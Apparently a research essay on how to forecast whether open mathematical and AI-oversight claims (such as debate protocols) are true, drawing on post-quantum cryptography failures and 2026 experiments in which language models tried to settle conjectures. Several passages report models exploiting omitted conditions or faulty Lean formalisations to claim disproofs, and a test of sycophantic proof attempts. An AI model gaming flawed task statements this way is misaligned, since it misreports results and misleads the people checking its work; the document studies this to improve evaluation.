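Cryptography is a closer comparison for alignment claims than number theory, because its open claims are also about opponents. An encryption scheme is secure if no attacker with realistic computing power can read the messages, much as debate works only if no dishonest debater with realistic computing power can beat an honest one. Nobody has proved that any public-key scheme (one that lets strangers communicate securely without first sharing a secret) resists every efficient attacker, and a proof would also show that P and NP differ. People use these schemes anyway. According to Cloudflare's *Why we cannot wait for better post-quantum signature algorithms*, everyone has relied on RSA and elliptic curves for decades, and most of the traffic the company handles already uses ML-KEM, which became a US standard only in 2024.

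### How a reduction moves trust

Cryptographers try to prove a scheme secure by finding a reduction, a procedure that turns any successful attack on the scheme into a solution of some simpler mathematical problem. If that problem is hard, the scheme is secure, so users have to trust only one named assumption instead of the whole scheme. The theorem about prover-estimator debate similarly replaces trust in the protocol with trust in the assumption that arguments are stable.

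ML-KEM, formerly called Kyber, relies on the assumed difficulty of a version of learning with errors (LWE). In LWE, someone picks a secret list of whole numbers and publishes many linear equations in them, each with a small random error. The arithmetic uses remainders on division by a fixed number. Nobody knows a fast way to recover the secret from these equations, though school algebra would be enough if there were no errors. ML-KEM uses module-LWE, in which the equations have extra structure that makes the keys smaller.

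The security that a reduction guarantees can be weaker than the hardness of the problem it relies on. Suppose a reduction turns an attack that takes 2ᵗ operations into a solution to the problem that takes 2ᵗ⁺⁴⁰. If the problem takes at least 2¹²⁸ operations to solve, the theorem rules out only attacks that take fewer than 2⁸⁸ operations. The cr.yp.to blog (2026) criticizes Kyber's documentation for basing Kyber's security on module-LWE at the start but not disclosing until page 19 that the theorem connecting them is a "non-tight reduction".

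It isn't clear that schemes with security reductions fail less often than schemes without them. In *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes* (Bernstein, 2023), the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein points out that any scheme is provably as secure as itself, so a reduction is only as good as the underlying problem. He found one author who claimed, with only anecdotes as evidence, that design errors usually let attackers bypass the hard problem. He also found a survey of failures among "provably secure" schemes, but it didn't count failures among other schemes.

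The exact form of the assumption also matters. Some reductions assume only that attackers can't find a secret, while others make the stronger assumption that attackers can't tell the scheme's output from random noise. Bernstein (2024) notes that cryptanalysts mostly study the problem of finding the secret, and that occasional work on telling outputs from noise has produced some easy breaks. One of these breaks applies to a version of LWE whose equations involve polynomials, with xⁿ treated as 1. Setting x to 1 reduces each equation to one about single numbers, and an attacker can try every value. This shows that the equations aren't random, even though the secret polynomial may still be hard to find.

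### The post-quantum contest

A large quantum computer would break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, so the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held a contest for replacements and posted 69 complete submissions in 2017. These submissions avoid the selection bias of a list of settled conjectures, because they include the schemes that nobody has broken.

Bernstein and Lange (2020), in *Crypto horror stories*, counted eight submissions under attack by the end of 2017, within days of their publication. A talk at the hacker conference 35C3 (2018) reported 22 a year later. Bernstein's 2023 study used a stricter definition. It counted a scheme as broken only if someone had publicly shown that its smallest version was easier to break than AES-128, a standard cipher whose keys take about 2¹⁴³ elementary operations to search, and it treated unclear cases as unbroken. The failures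 range from a scheme whose signatures attackers could forge in under a second to one that fell short of the AES-128 target by a factor of about 2⁷.

| Group | Schemes | Broken by November 2023 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All submissions | 69 | 33 | 48% |
| Unbroken at the end of the first round (January 2019) | 48 | 12 | 25% |
| Unbroken then, and selected by NIST | 28 | 10 | 36% |
| Unbroken then, and dropped by NIST | 20 | 2 | 10% |

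Bernstein is not neutral, since he helped design several submissions and has sued NIST for its records. But he lists every scheme and every attack, so anyone can check his count.

Cryptanalysts broke 30% of the submissions during the first round, which lasted about thirteen months, and then about 6% of the remaining ones per year, so surviving the first round was some evidence that a scheme was secure. Even so, giving a scheme a 90% chance of being secure after a year of public review would have been badly overconfident.

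NIST's selection seems to have predicted security worse than chance. As a prediction that the 28 schemes it kept were more likely to survive than the 20 it dropped, the selection has an AUROC of 0.33, where random guessing gets 0.5. Bernstein calculates that choosing 28 schemes at random would do this badly less than 1% of the time. He suggests that NIST may have favoured fast schemes, or that the schemes it chose may have attracted more attacks.

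But his calculation treats the failures as independent, and he warns that they aren't. Four of the ten broken selections belong to one family and were broken together, and two others were nearly identical. If each of these groups counts as a single scheme, six of NIST's 24 selections failed, and a random choice would do at least as badly about 19% of the time. That leaves little evidence that NIST chose badly. The evidence that failures are common holds up better, because if each scheme had a 10% chance of failing, six or more out of 24 would fail only about 3% of the time.

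Bernstein's seems to be the latest full count of the 69, but NIST has since run a second contest, for signature schemes. In *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (NIST, 2026), the agency announced the nine schemes that remained after 18 months of evaluation. A few months later, Anthropic reported that its Mythos model had improved the best known attack on one of them, HAWK, in 60 hours of work. This effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys, after experts had reviewed the scheme for two years. According to Samaa TV's *Anthropic AI helps uncover fatal flaw in quantum-resistant HAWK algorithm*, the computing cost about $100,000 and HAWK's developer withdrew the scheme. Failure rates from before such models existed may therefore underestimate future rates.

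### SIKE and Rainbow

The two best-known failures both happened in 2022, and both schemes had seemed safe for a long time.

SIKE grew out of a 2011 proposal by David Jao and Luca De Feo. Its secret is a map from one elliptic curve to another. Finding such a map from only the two curves still appears hard, but SIKE's public keys also revealed where the map sends certain points. In 2017 Christophe Petit used this extra information to break some unbalanced variants of the scheme, though not SIKE itself. In 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru combined the same information with a theorem from 1997 and recovered the keys of SIKE's smallest version. *High Dimensional Quantum Eavesdropping* (2024) gives the time as 62 minutes, while Bernstein quotes about ten minutes on a single processor core. Follow-up work broke a much larger version in 11 seconds.

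*High Dimensional Quantum Eavesdropping* cites three papers from 2021 as evidence that cryptographers widely considered SIKE secure. NIST evidently thought SIKE was promising, because it advanced the scheme to the contest's fourth round a few weeks before the attack. But "widely considered secure" is too vague to score, so we can't tell from the attack how badly calibrated these experts were.

Jintai Ding and Dieter Schmidt proposed the Rainbow signature scheme in 2005, and NIST made it a finalist in 2020. To forge a signature, an attacker has to solve a large system of quadratic equations, which the signer can solve because she knows how they were built. Rainbow stacks layers of an older scheme called unbalanced oil and vinegar (UOV) to make its signatures and keys smaller. Ward Beullens found an attack that exploits these layers and recovers a secret key in 53 hours on average on an ordinary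 laptop.

In both cases a plainer relative survived. UOV and SQIsign are among NIST's nine candidates. SQIsign is a signature scheme that uses maps between curves but does not publish SIKE's extra points. HAWK fits the pattern too, because the attack on it exploits a symmetry in the number system its designers chose and leaves the general problem behind the scheme intact.

### Which assumptions last

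Factoring has resisted attack by ordinary computers since RSA appeared in 1977, and the McEliece encryption scheme has resisted it since 1978. AES, which NIST adopted in 2001, has probably had more attention than any other cipher, and attacks still work only on weakened versions. People usually credit the survival of such assumptions to their age, how much attack they have withstood, their simplicity and their links to other problems. Bernstein says the literature proposes predictors of security without testing them scientifically, so none of these predictors has a scored record.

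A scheme's age is a poor guide to its security when few people have tried to break it. Rainbow lasted 17 years and SIKE's parent scheme 11. The kinds of attack people have tried also matter. Schneier (2024), in *Lattice-Based Cryptosystems and Quantum Cryptanalysis*, notes that people have tried and failed for decades to break lattice schemes, such as those based on LWE, on ordinary computers, but have done much less work on quantum attacks. None of the breaks in Bernstein's count used a quantum computer, though NIST held its contest because of quantum computers. Bernstein suspects that NIST's rules discouraged work on quantum attacks. A quantum attack had to take fewer than about 2⁶⁴ operations and an ordinary attack fewer than 2¹²⁸, and for nearly every submission the ordinary target was closer to being met.

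In the contest data, a scheme's family appears to predict very well whether it gets broken. Of NIST's 28 selections, 12 used lattices, and none of those had been broken by November 2023, while 10 of the other 16 had. But this is weaker evidence than the survival of 12 independent schemes would be, because one good lattice attack could break many of them at once.

Such an attack came closer in November 2026, when Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for certain structured lattice problems, including some variants of module-LWE. Its running time grows much more slowly than people had expected, though unstructured lattices were again unaffected. IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie* (2026) reports that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be nowhere near enough to break the smallest version of ML-KEM. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum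 Migration* says that a panel of 21 independent cryptographers found that the method needs more computation than known attacks at the sizes people use. An asymptotic claim about structured lattices can therefore fail while a particular key size stays secure, so a forecaster needs to know which claim she is being asked about.

The exponential time hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999, failed even though it fits in one sentence and is linked to other problems. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each variable so that a list of conditions, each on at most three variables, all hold. ETH says that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. Refuting it would also give faster algorithms for many other well-studied problems, so everyone who had failed to find those algorithms had indirectly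 tested it.

OpenAI announced a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) on 26 October 2026, and Anthropic announced another within hours. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reported that OpenAI had checked its proof in Lean and that Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams would lead an outside review. A month later, *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reported a simpler refutation. Two separate proofs and a machine check make it very likely that the hypothesis is false, though Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* (2026) still described the results as claims in December.

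Expert opinion on ETH had some value. According to The News International's *AI models challenge one of Computer Science's biggest assumptions*, Williams was a longtime sceptic, while Paturi was surprised by the result. In 2018, Williams had put only 80% on P and NP being different. Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026) relays Williams's account that OpenAI was reasonably confident its result broke no encryption. About a month later, IT-Administrator mentioned new attacks on structured lattices that build on the result and run on ordinary computers in slightly less than exponential time.

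A similar hardness conjecture, by contrast, seems to have been proved. In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that certain polynomials are easy to define but have no efficient formula-like computation, a claim known as VP ≠ VNP. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that both companies published machine-checked proofs of it on 23 November, although no full review by human experts was on record. Valiant's conjecture and ETH were both old, simple and central to their subject, so a forecaster who relied on those features would have given both high probabilities and been wrong about one.

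Extra structure is a more promising warning sign, since it helped attackers defeat SIKE, Rainbow and HAWK. But such a pattern is easy to spot after the failures, and many structured schemes remain unbroken. Earlier partial attacks are similarly ambiguous. Petit's warning preceded the break of SIKE, but researchers also improved their attacks on lattices every year from 2018 to 2023 without clearly breaking the leading schemes. To test either sign fairly, somebody would have to score every submission on it before seeing which ones failed, then check the rule on a later contest.

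### Fewer attackers and harder checks

The contest's 25% failure rate can't be applied directly to debate. The contest rewarded small keys and high speed, which pushed designers to take risks. Designers of oversight schemes face some of the same pressure, because they want to use fewer human answers and less computing power, but nobody knows whether it produces errors at a similar rate. Teams also changed their submissions in response to attacks by adjusting parameters, as *On Heuristic Models, Assumptions, and Parameters* (2022) describes. Bernstein counts a repaired scheme as a new one, and anyone scoring forecasts about oversight protocols would have to do the same.

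The biggest difference between cryptographic assumptions and formal claims about AI oversight is how hard people look for failures. Cryptanalysts build careers on breaking schemes, and companies and governments pay for the work. Few people have tried to break formal claims about oversight, and the error in the earlier version of the paper on prover-estimator debate was found by three people who wrote the corrected paper. Suppose someone gives a claim a probability of 0.5. If five years of determined attack would have a 90% chance of refuting a false claim, and the claim is still unrefuted after those years, its probability rises to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.05), or 0.91. If so few people look that a false claim has only a 10% chance of being refuted in that time, the probability rises only to 0.53.

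Broken encryption is also unusually easy to demonstrate. Anyone who doubted the attack on SIKE could run the code and watch it recover a key. When an attack can't be demonstrated, even specialists can be unsure for a while whether it works. In April 2024, Chen's *Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems* claimed a fast quantum algorithm for LWE with certain parameters, which nobody could run without a large quantum computer. Olejnik's *Shockwaves in security community, but post-quantum cryptography not broken after all* reports that two readers independently found a bug in the ninth step, and that Chen withdrew the claim.

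To refute a claim about debate, someone must find a dishonest strategy and argue that no computationally feasible honest strategy beats it. Verifying the refutation is therefore more like checking Chen's paper than running the attack on SIKE. The argument may also depend on a cryptographic assumption, just as the obfuscated argument about a product of two primes works only if factoring is hard.

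## Experiments with language models on open conjectures

Mathematicians settle conjectures too slowly for anyone to score their forecasts properly. A language model can attempt a hundred in a few weeks, and an experimenter can fix the list beforehand so that the record includes failures as well as successes. Two experiments from 2026 did this on a large scale. One collected forecasts of success, and the other produced well over a hundred proofs and disproofs, but neither asked a model how likely each conjecture was to be true.

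### One hundred forecasts in geometric analysis

Khaitan and colleagues picked geometric analysis, which uses calculus to study curved shapes, because some of them work in it and could judge the answers. On 12 August 2026 they had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling in one or two focused sessions. They asked for half to be obscure and half to be fairly well known in the field. For each conjecture, the model gave a probability, between 0.50 and 0.99, that it would find a complete proof or a counterexample. It then worked on all 100 until 1 September, running several copies of itself in parallel, with access to published papers and mathematical software. An answer counted only after a separate copy had checked it.

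Thirteen of the 100 entries were excluded. Eight were no longer open when the model made its forecasts. The model had solved two of these while drawing up the list, and other people had solved the other six, five of which the model had listed as open. Three entries were not clear true-or-false questions. In the last two, the written statement omitted a condition, and the model exploited the omission.

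If the model's forecasts had been calibrated, it would have settled about 54 of the remaining 87. It settled nine.

| Stated probability | Problems | Mean forecast | Settled | Share settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 2 | 5% |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 1 | 5% |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 3 | 18% |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 3 | 38% |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 87 | 0.617 | 9 | 10% |

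A forecaster who gave every problem a 10% chance would have had a Brier score of 0.093, compared with the model's 0.351. The expected calibration error was 0.513. Because the model was overconfident in every band, this error equals the gap between its mean forecast and the success rate.

The AUROC of 0.714 suggests that the ranking was somewhat informative. The model settled four of the 17 problems (24%) to which it gave a probability of 0.75 or higher, and five of the other 70 (7%). But the gain in Brier score is small. Replacing the forecasts in each band with that band's success rate lowers the score to 0.083, barely better than the 0.093 from forecasting the overall success rate for every problem, even though this correction uses the outcomes it is scored on.

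The ranking also rests on about six independent successes rather than nine, because one argument settled two related problems and another method settled three. When Khaitan and colleagues resampled the problems in related groups, the 95% interval for the AUROC ran from 0.41 to 0.91, so the model may have had no ranking ability. Eight of the nine successes came from the obscure half of the list. The model had assigned a probability of 0.50, the lowest it was allowed, to the only success in the better-known half. Khaitan and colleagues don't report how much effort went into each problem. If the model worked hardest on the problems it had rated highest, its ranking would look better than it was.

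The model chose the problems itself, and nobody knows how it would have done on problems it put below 0.5. A calibrated forecaster who kept only the problems it put above 0.5 would still settle more than half of them, so this selection doesn't excuse the overconfidence. But the request for 100 such problems may have pushed the probabilities up. If the model had found only 20 good prospects, it would have had to exaggerate the probabilities of the rest to fill the list, and nearly half the forecasts are in the lowest band. That can't be the whole explanation, since the model settled only three of the nine problems it put at 0.8 or above. The study also covers only one model and one field.

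Khaitan and colleagues describe the recurring mistake of treating a reduction as a proof. The model gave a probability of 0.85 to a conjecture that a certain surface has index four, where the index counts the independent ways in which the surface is unstable. It reduced the conjecture to finding the signs of two explicit quantities, but couldn't determine them. Its only forecast of 0.90 similarly ended with inequalities it couldn't prove. Theorems about oversight schemes also often reduce a protocol's soundness to a simpler condition, so a forecaster could easily make the same mistake there.

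Refuting a conjecture also counted as a success for the forecast. The model gave a probability of 0.55 to settling whether the area and genus (number of holes) of certain surfaces limit their index in a particular way. It constructed surfaces of arbitrarily large area whose index is always 1, which refutes any limit of the conjectured kind.

### 492 conjectures about integer sequences

OEIS Open, the benchmark by Adamczewski of the research group Epoch AI, tests whether models can settle conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a public database. A Google DeepMind team started from 2,649 of these conjectures and had a Gemini model choose 500 that were interesting, not famous and good candidates for automated proof. An AI agent then wrote them in Lean. Eight dropped out for technical reasons, leaving 492. A model settles a conjecture by submitting a Lean proof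 of it or of its negation. A computer checks every result, but the benchmark collects no forecasts.

With a budget of $50 per conjecture, Claude Opus 4.8 settled 147 of them, or 30%, GPT-5.5 settled 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 22%. DeepMind's own, much more elaborate system had settled 44, or 9%. On a random subset of 100 with a budget of $200 each, Claude Fable 5 reached 44% and GPT-5.6 Sol 43%. Each tenfold increase in spending added roughly ten percentage points, but access to 476,000 mathematics papers made no difference. Adamczewski (2026) put the total across all his runs at 160 in *Language models resolving OEIS conjectures*, a post to a mailing list for OEIS contributors.

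Success rates like these depend heavily on who picks the problems. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, used the same rules on 68 of Paul Erdős's open problems, which Thomas Bloom had selected for interest and difficulty from 652 on a website devoted to Erdős's problems. GPT-6 Astra, with a budget of $300 per problem, scored 3%. Success rates also depend on who else is trying. Epoch AI (2026) has since listed 17 of the 68 as solved, with or without AI. The benchmark score would therefore have been far too low as an estimate of the chance that a given problem would be solved by the end of the year.

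### Proofs and disproofs

OEIS Open could in principle supply a base rate for how often ordinary conjectures are true, which famous conjectures can't. Adamczewski lists the 100 most expensive of the 153 conjectures that Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Fable 5 settled. The models proved 76 of those 100 and disproved the other 24.

The split between proofs and disproofs seems to change with cost. The five most expensive results are all proofs. In the 100-conjecture subset, which also includes cheap results, the numbers of proofs and disproofs appear roughly equal. If the full set is similar, most of the 53 cheapest results must be disproofs. That would make sense because a model can find a small counterexample with a few minutes of computing. If so, the measured share of true conjectures would probably rise with the budget, just as it rises over the decades when false conjectures are resolved first.

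Of the 492 conjectures, 76 have been proved and 24 disproved. The rest are unsettled, so anywhere from 15% to 95% of the 492 could be true.

Many entries join several claims, so an entry can also count as "disproved" when only one of its claims is false. In 2015 Zhi-Wei Sun, who proposed 37% of the set, conjectured that one of his sequences is positive for every n above 2 and that it equals 1 only at n = 1, 4 and 6. A model found that it also equals 1 at n = 51,156. This refutes the conjunction but leaves the more interesting first claim open. In another case, a model proved that two claims in one conjecture contradict each other, without showing which is false. A forecaster who gives 0.9 to each of two independent claims should give only 0.81 to the pair, so a collection with many compound conjectures will have a low base rate of true conjectures for reasons that have little to do with the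 proposers' judgement.

Some of the disproofs show how little small cases can prove. In 2018 Sun conjectured that every whole number above 1 is the sum of two squares and two numbers from the sequence 1, 3, 10, 35, 126, ... A model showed that 800,322,180 is not such a sum, at a cost of about $7.

These figures are a poor guide to claims about oversight schemes. People usually find OEIS conjectures by computing terms and noticing a pattern, whereas claims about debate mostly come from attempts to prove theorems. For 47% of the conjectures, the sequence's OEIS entry has no links or references, which suggests that few people had tried to prove them. Gemini also selected the conjectures for their suitability for automated proof, which may have favoured true ones.

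### When the formal statement is wrong

A contributor to the OEIS mailing list asked how a wrong disproof could pass Lean's automatic check, and Adamczewski answered that the statements had been formalised incorrectly.

This happened in both experiments. In one of the problems that Khaitan and colleagues excluded, an equation contains a quantity raised to the power a. The written statement allowed a = 0, which makes the quantity equal to 1 everywhere and the equation true of every function, so the model easily found a function that contradicted the conjecture. The other excluded problem is about surfaces with weights. The original conjecture requires whole-number weights, but the written version omitted this requirement, and the model's counterexample was a stack of infinitely many parallel planes with tiny fractional weights.

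Counting these two loopholes as successes raises the number of problems settled from nine to 11, out of the 92 that were open at the time of the forecasts, and lowers the AUROC on those 92 from 0.718 to 0.660.

Khaitan and colleagues also tested their Lean files for faithfulness. One model translated each formal statement back into literal English, and another compared the result with the source. On an early draft, this caught two errors, one of which would have made a condition impossible to satisfy. All 13 final files passed, including those for the two loopholes, so the check evidently doesn't catch a condition dropped before the translation into Lean. Lean's library lacks much of geometric analysis. For most of the nine successes, the Lean file proves the core of the argument but assumes some geometric facts, so specialists still have to confirm that those facts are true and fit the problem.

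Integer sequences should be safer because their definitions are short. The DeepMind team had people review all 44 of the conjectures that its system settled, and they found no misformalisations. Later runs did turn up some:

- A second proof checker rejected the solutions to five of Claude Opus 4.8's conjectures because the Lean statements had an unusual defect. It also accepted two that the first checker had run out of resources to verify, which makes the score 144 instead of 147.
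- A conjecture says that a sequence is defined for every positive n. The Lean version included zero, and a model disproved it by taking n = 0. Another model, which wrote the plain-language summary, noticed that zero isn't positive.
- The OEIS contributor Antti Karttunen found that a claimed disproof of one of his own conjectures was wrong, because the formal version had confused one sequence with another.
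- A conjecture about the maximum number of regions that overlapping pentagrams can form became, in Lean, a statement about the smaller of two whole numbers. Its proof contains no geometry.
- In a conjecture that two sequences agree after a shift, the formal version defined the second sequence as a copy of the first.

Adamczewski suggests distrusting any result that cost less than $5, since a broken statement is usually easy to settle. This rule would set aside a large share of the results, about 68 of 153 by the costs in his paper, and would still miss some broken statements. The pentagram proof, for example, cost $10. Adamczewski says the disproof that Karttunen rejected cost under $1, but his paper lists a $6 run for the same conjecture.

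Nobody has checked all 492 statements, so the error rate is unknown. It is probably higher among the settled conjectures than in the whole set. For example, if 5% of the statements were wrong, and models settled 90% of the wrong ones and 27% of the sound ones, about 22 of 148 settled statements would be wrong, or 15%.

Errors in translating conjectures into Lean can make a well-calibrated forecaster look overconfident over many conjectures. Suppose she correctly gives a conjecture a probability of 0.9, but there is a 10% chance that its Lean version has a loophole that makes it false. The chance that the benchmark will record it as true is then 0.81.

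### Asking models what is true

Some recent tests ask models whether statements are true, but the statements are very easy. About 94% of the items in the main benchmark of *FormInv* (2026) are true, so a model could do very well by agreeing with everything. *FormInv* therefore includes a pilot with 25 versions of five false claims, such as that every whole number from 2 upwards is prime. Of the eight models tested, OpenAI's o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 made no mistakes. Several others accepted that two sets A and B are equal whenever their overlap is A, which is false if A is only part of B. The pilot is too small and too easy to be much evidence of how models would judge open conjectures.

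Another kind of test doesn't directly ask the model whether a statement is true. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the evaluation platform MathArena, alters a true statement to make it false and asks a model to prove it. The model gets two points if it says that the statement is false or makes clear that its proof covers only a corrected version, and none if it proceeds as though the statement were true. This measures sycophancy as much as mathematical judgement, because a request for a proof implies that one exists. A model could fail the test and still give sensible odds when asked neutrally whether the statement is true.

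In *Gödel Test*, Feldman and Karbasi (2025) wrote five new problems in combinatorial optimisation, their specialty, that they thought a good student could solve within a day. They gave GPT-5 the problems and one or two relevant papers, but not their conjectured answers. GPT-5 got three nearly right. On one of these, it derived a different bound from the one they had conjectured, and when they checked it, they found that their conjecture was false. The fifth problem was harder than they had thought, and they no longer have a clear conjecture for it. Five problems are too few to estimate a failure rate, but the two specialists were wrong about at least one claim that they had considered easy.

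GPT-5's proofs for the last two problems were wrong, though Feldman and Karbasi found them plausible and even convincing until they checked them in detail. A predictor that raises its credence after reading a proof sketch may therefore raise it too much. For example, if a model can produce a convincing proof for 90% of true claims and 60% of false ones, seeing such a proof should raise a credence of 0.5 only to 0.6.

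Saurav Kadavath and co-authors reported in 2022 that language models "mostly" know what they know. In the same year, Stephanie Lin and co-authors trained a model to express its uncertainty in words. Khaitan and colleagues summarise later work as finding that models' stated confidence is much higher than their accuracy. Researchers could train a model to assign probabilities to conjectures by using the Brier score as its reward, but what it learned would depend on which outcome they scored. If they scored whether the model settled each conjecture, it would learn to predict its own success. To learn to predict truth, it would have to train on whether settled conjectures were proved or disproved, and its probabilities would then reflect any bias in which conjectures get settled.

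### Checking probabilities before anything resolves

Betting against a model can expose inconsistent answers, as in the earlier example about Bob's circuit in prover-estimator debate. The simplest case is a claim and its negation. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.7 to the claim that a polynomial-time method can construct Bob and, in a separate conversation, 0.5 to the claim that no such method exists. Someone could sell the model two bets for $1.20 in total, each paying $1 if its claim is true, and would have to pay out only $1 because exactly one of the claims is true.

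This works only if the question is whether the claim is true, because the chance that somebody proves the claim by 2030 and the chance that somebody refutes it by 2030 can add up to much less than 1.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned the betting argument into a score. They treat the model's probabilities as the prices of a market maker. If a trader moves the probability of a claim from p to p′ and the claim is true, she earns ln(p′/p). The model's inconsistency is the largest profit that a trader can guarantee. When a model gives a claim probability a and its negation probability b, the score is

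−2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

If the model gives the claim 0.7 and its negation 0.5, the score is −2 ln(√0.35 + √0.15), or about 0.043. Paleka and colleagues count a pair as a failure if its score is 0.01 or more, which is about the score for 0.5 and 0.6. The trader's best move also suggests a repair, which is to set the claim at 0.60 and its negation at 0.40. These values are a compromise between the model's two answers on the log-odds scale.

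The score penalizes the same gap more heavily near 0 and 1. For example, the pairs 0.89 and 0.01, and 0.5 and 0.6, both miss a total of 1 by 0.1, but the first pair scores about 0.057. This is reasonable, because a probability of 0.89 for the claim means odds of about 8 to 1 in its favor, while a probability of 0.01 for the negation implies odds of 99 to 1. That difference matters to a developer who needs a probability above 0.98.

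Paleka and colleagues applied ten such checks to forecasters built from eight language models from 2024, using questions about world events. OpenAI's o1-mini failed the negation check on more than half of the pairs. Inconsistency on that check did not reliably indicate bad forecasting. Across forecasters, its correlation with the Brier score was 0.60 for questions from forecasting websites but −0.36 for questions made from news articles.

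A check on conditional probabilities did much better, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.71. It tests whether the probability of A, times the probability of B given A, equals the probability that both are true. A model that answers 0.5 to everything passes the negation check but fails this one, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. Part of the correlation may only reflect that stronger models are better at everything. None of the questions were about mathematics.

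Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o mini's answers by the trader's method. This made the answers more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but it didn't reliably improve consistency on other checks or the accuracy of the model's forecasts.

Mathematics is a good subject for consistency checks because the logical relations between claims can be proved. OEIS Open includes a few ready-made examples. In 2012 Sun proposed a stronger version of Goldbach's conjecture, in which the two primes are p and q, and p − 6 and q + 6 must also be prime. A Lean proof confirms that his version, together with a similar claim about odd numbers, implies Goldbach's conjecture, so a model should not give Sun's combined claim a higher probability than Goldbach's conjecture.

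An experimenter might also catch misformalisations by asking a model for the probability of a conjecture in ordinary English and, separately, the probability of its Lean version. If the model gave 0.7 to the claim that a sequence is defined for every positive n, but 0.01 to a Lean version that includes n = 0, the gap would be a reason to reread the Lean statement before anyone paid for a proof.

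## Testing and using a predictor on alignment claims

Consistency checks can expose some bad probabilities, but only outcomes can show whether a predictor is calibrated. A predictor that is calibrated overall may still be unreliable on claims about oversight schemes. Suppose a model assigned a probability of 0.9 to each of 1,000 claims, of which 980 were ordinary conjectures and 20 were about oversight. If 892 of the ordinary conjectures and 8 of the oversight claims were true, the model would look perfectly calibrated because 900 of the 1,000 claims were true, even though only 40% of the oversight claims were.

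### Would a good record carry over?

There are few alignment claims, so a predictor has hardly any settled examples to learn from and can't be scored on those alone. But most of the mathematics comes from older fields. The debate theorems are about circuits, games and interactive proofs, where researchers have settled thousands of claims. A predictor that is accurate on those claims has much of the skill it needs for alignment claims. This argument is convincing for the claim that some debates need log n + 6 bits, which is really about circuit size. It is weaker for claims about what a training run will find, because there are fewer comparable theorems.

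Alignment claims are also new. A predictor trained on famous conjectures may have learned that open conjectures are usually true, because mathematicians had already ruled out many of the false ones. An experimenter can correct for this by testing the predictor on ordinary conjectures that are as new and neglected as the alignment claims. Adamczewski found a proposal date for 489 of his 492 conjectures about integer sequences and counted the works that cite each sequence, so an experimenter could already select such a subset.

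Small changes in a definition can make an alignment claim false. For example, a simplified reward can be unhackable over a finite set of policies but not over all stationary ones. A predictor that has only a general impression of the topic will give both versions about the same probability. This sensitivity to definitions makes testing easier, because an experimenter can ask about both versions and see whether the answers differ. It is still a problem for the developer, because researchers often repair a flawed statement instead of abandoning it. She may want one probability for the statement as written and another for the existence of a repair that makes the constants at most ten times worse, though only the first can be scored cleanly.

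If many claims depend on the same assumption, they may all fail together. This correlation makes a short track record noisy, but it doesn't make the individual probabilities wrong. An experimenter can ask separately how likely the assumption is and how likely the claim is if the assumption holds. Researchers can sometimes settle the conditional claim when they can't settle the assumption. But a conditional theorem may turn out to be useless because its assumption is false. For example, a theorem that assumes the exponential time hypothesis remains valid after the refutations of October 2026, but no longer guarantees its conclusion.

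The last worry is that a predictor may overestimate how often claims are true, because it learns from papers by researchers who hope their protocols work. But researchers also tend to drop claims they have come to doubt, so published claims could be true more often than average. It isn't obvious which effect is larger. An experimenter could at least measure how much the wording matters by giving the predictor the same formal statement twice, once about an "honest debater" and a "judge" and once about "player 1" and a "verifier". Since the mathematics is identical, any systematic difference in the predicted probabilities must come from the wording.

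### Designing the test

The test should start with several research groups registering every conjecture and lemma they plan to attempt, including the ones that later fail and would never appear in a paper. Somebody would write each claim in Lean with explicit constants, so that one counterexample could refute a claimed bound. Another person would translate the Lean back into English without seeing the original, and the group would compare the two English versions. The organisers would then publish a cryptographic hash of the file, so nobody could change a statement without others noticing.

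Each claim needs to be paired with another, most simply its negation, which the experimenter would give to the predictor in a separate conversation. A model that agrees with everything and gives 0.9 to both would have an average Brier score of (0.01 + 0.81)/2 = 0.41, far worse than the 0.25 it would get by always answering 0.5. But a claim and its negation count as only one observation, since whether one is true determines whether the other is.

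An altered version is more informative because it might be true or false independently of the original. For instance, the experimenter could drop a stability condition or let the judge read one bit fewer. The alteration has to be one a competent researcher might have proposed. Otherwise the predictor could learn to spot altered statements by their oddness, without judging the mathematics.

The predictor must give its probabilities before anyone settles the claims, and without web access. Its training data must also end before the results appear. Adamczewski followed this rule for the models he tested, and he suggests that tests of later models drop any conjecture settled before the model's training ended.

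Recent theorems can provide extra test cases. For example, a model whose training ended in September 2026 could be tested on the theorem of Li and colleagues, which came out in October. But published results are mostly proofs of what somebody hoped to prove, so a model could score well on them by giving every claim a high probability. They are useful only if they are paired with altered versions and had not already leaked through talks or drafts before training ended.

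To settle the claims, the organisers should try as hard to disprove each claim as to prove it. They could copy Adamczewski's precautions against cheating. His models write proofs in a sealed software container, a second container compiles them, and a third checks them against a trusted copy of the statement. None of the containers has network access, and the checker rejects proofs that add axioms or change a definition.

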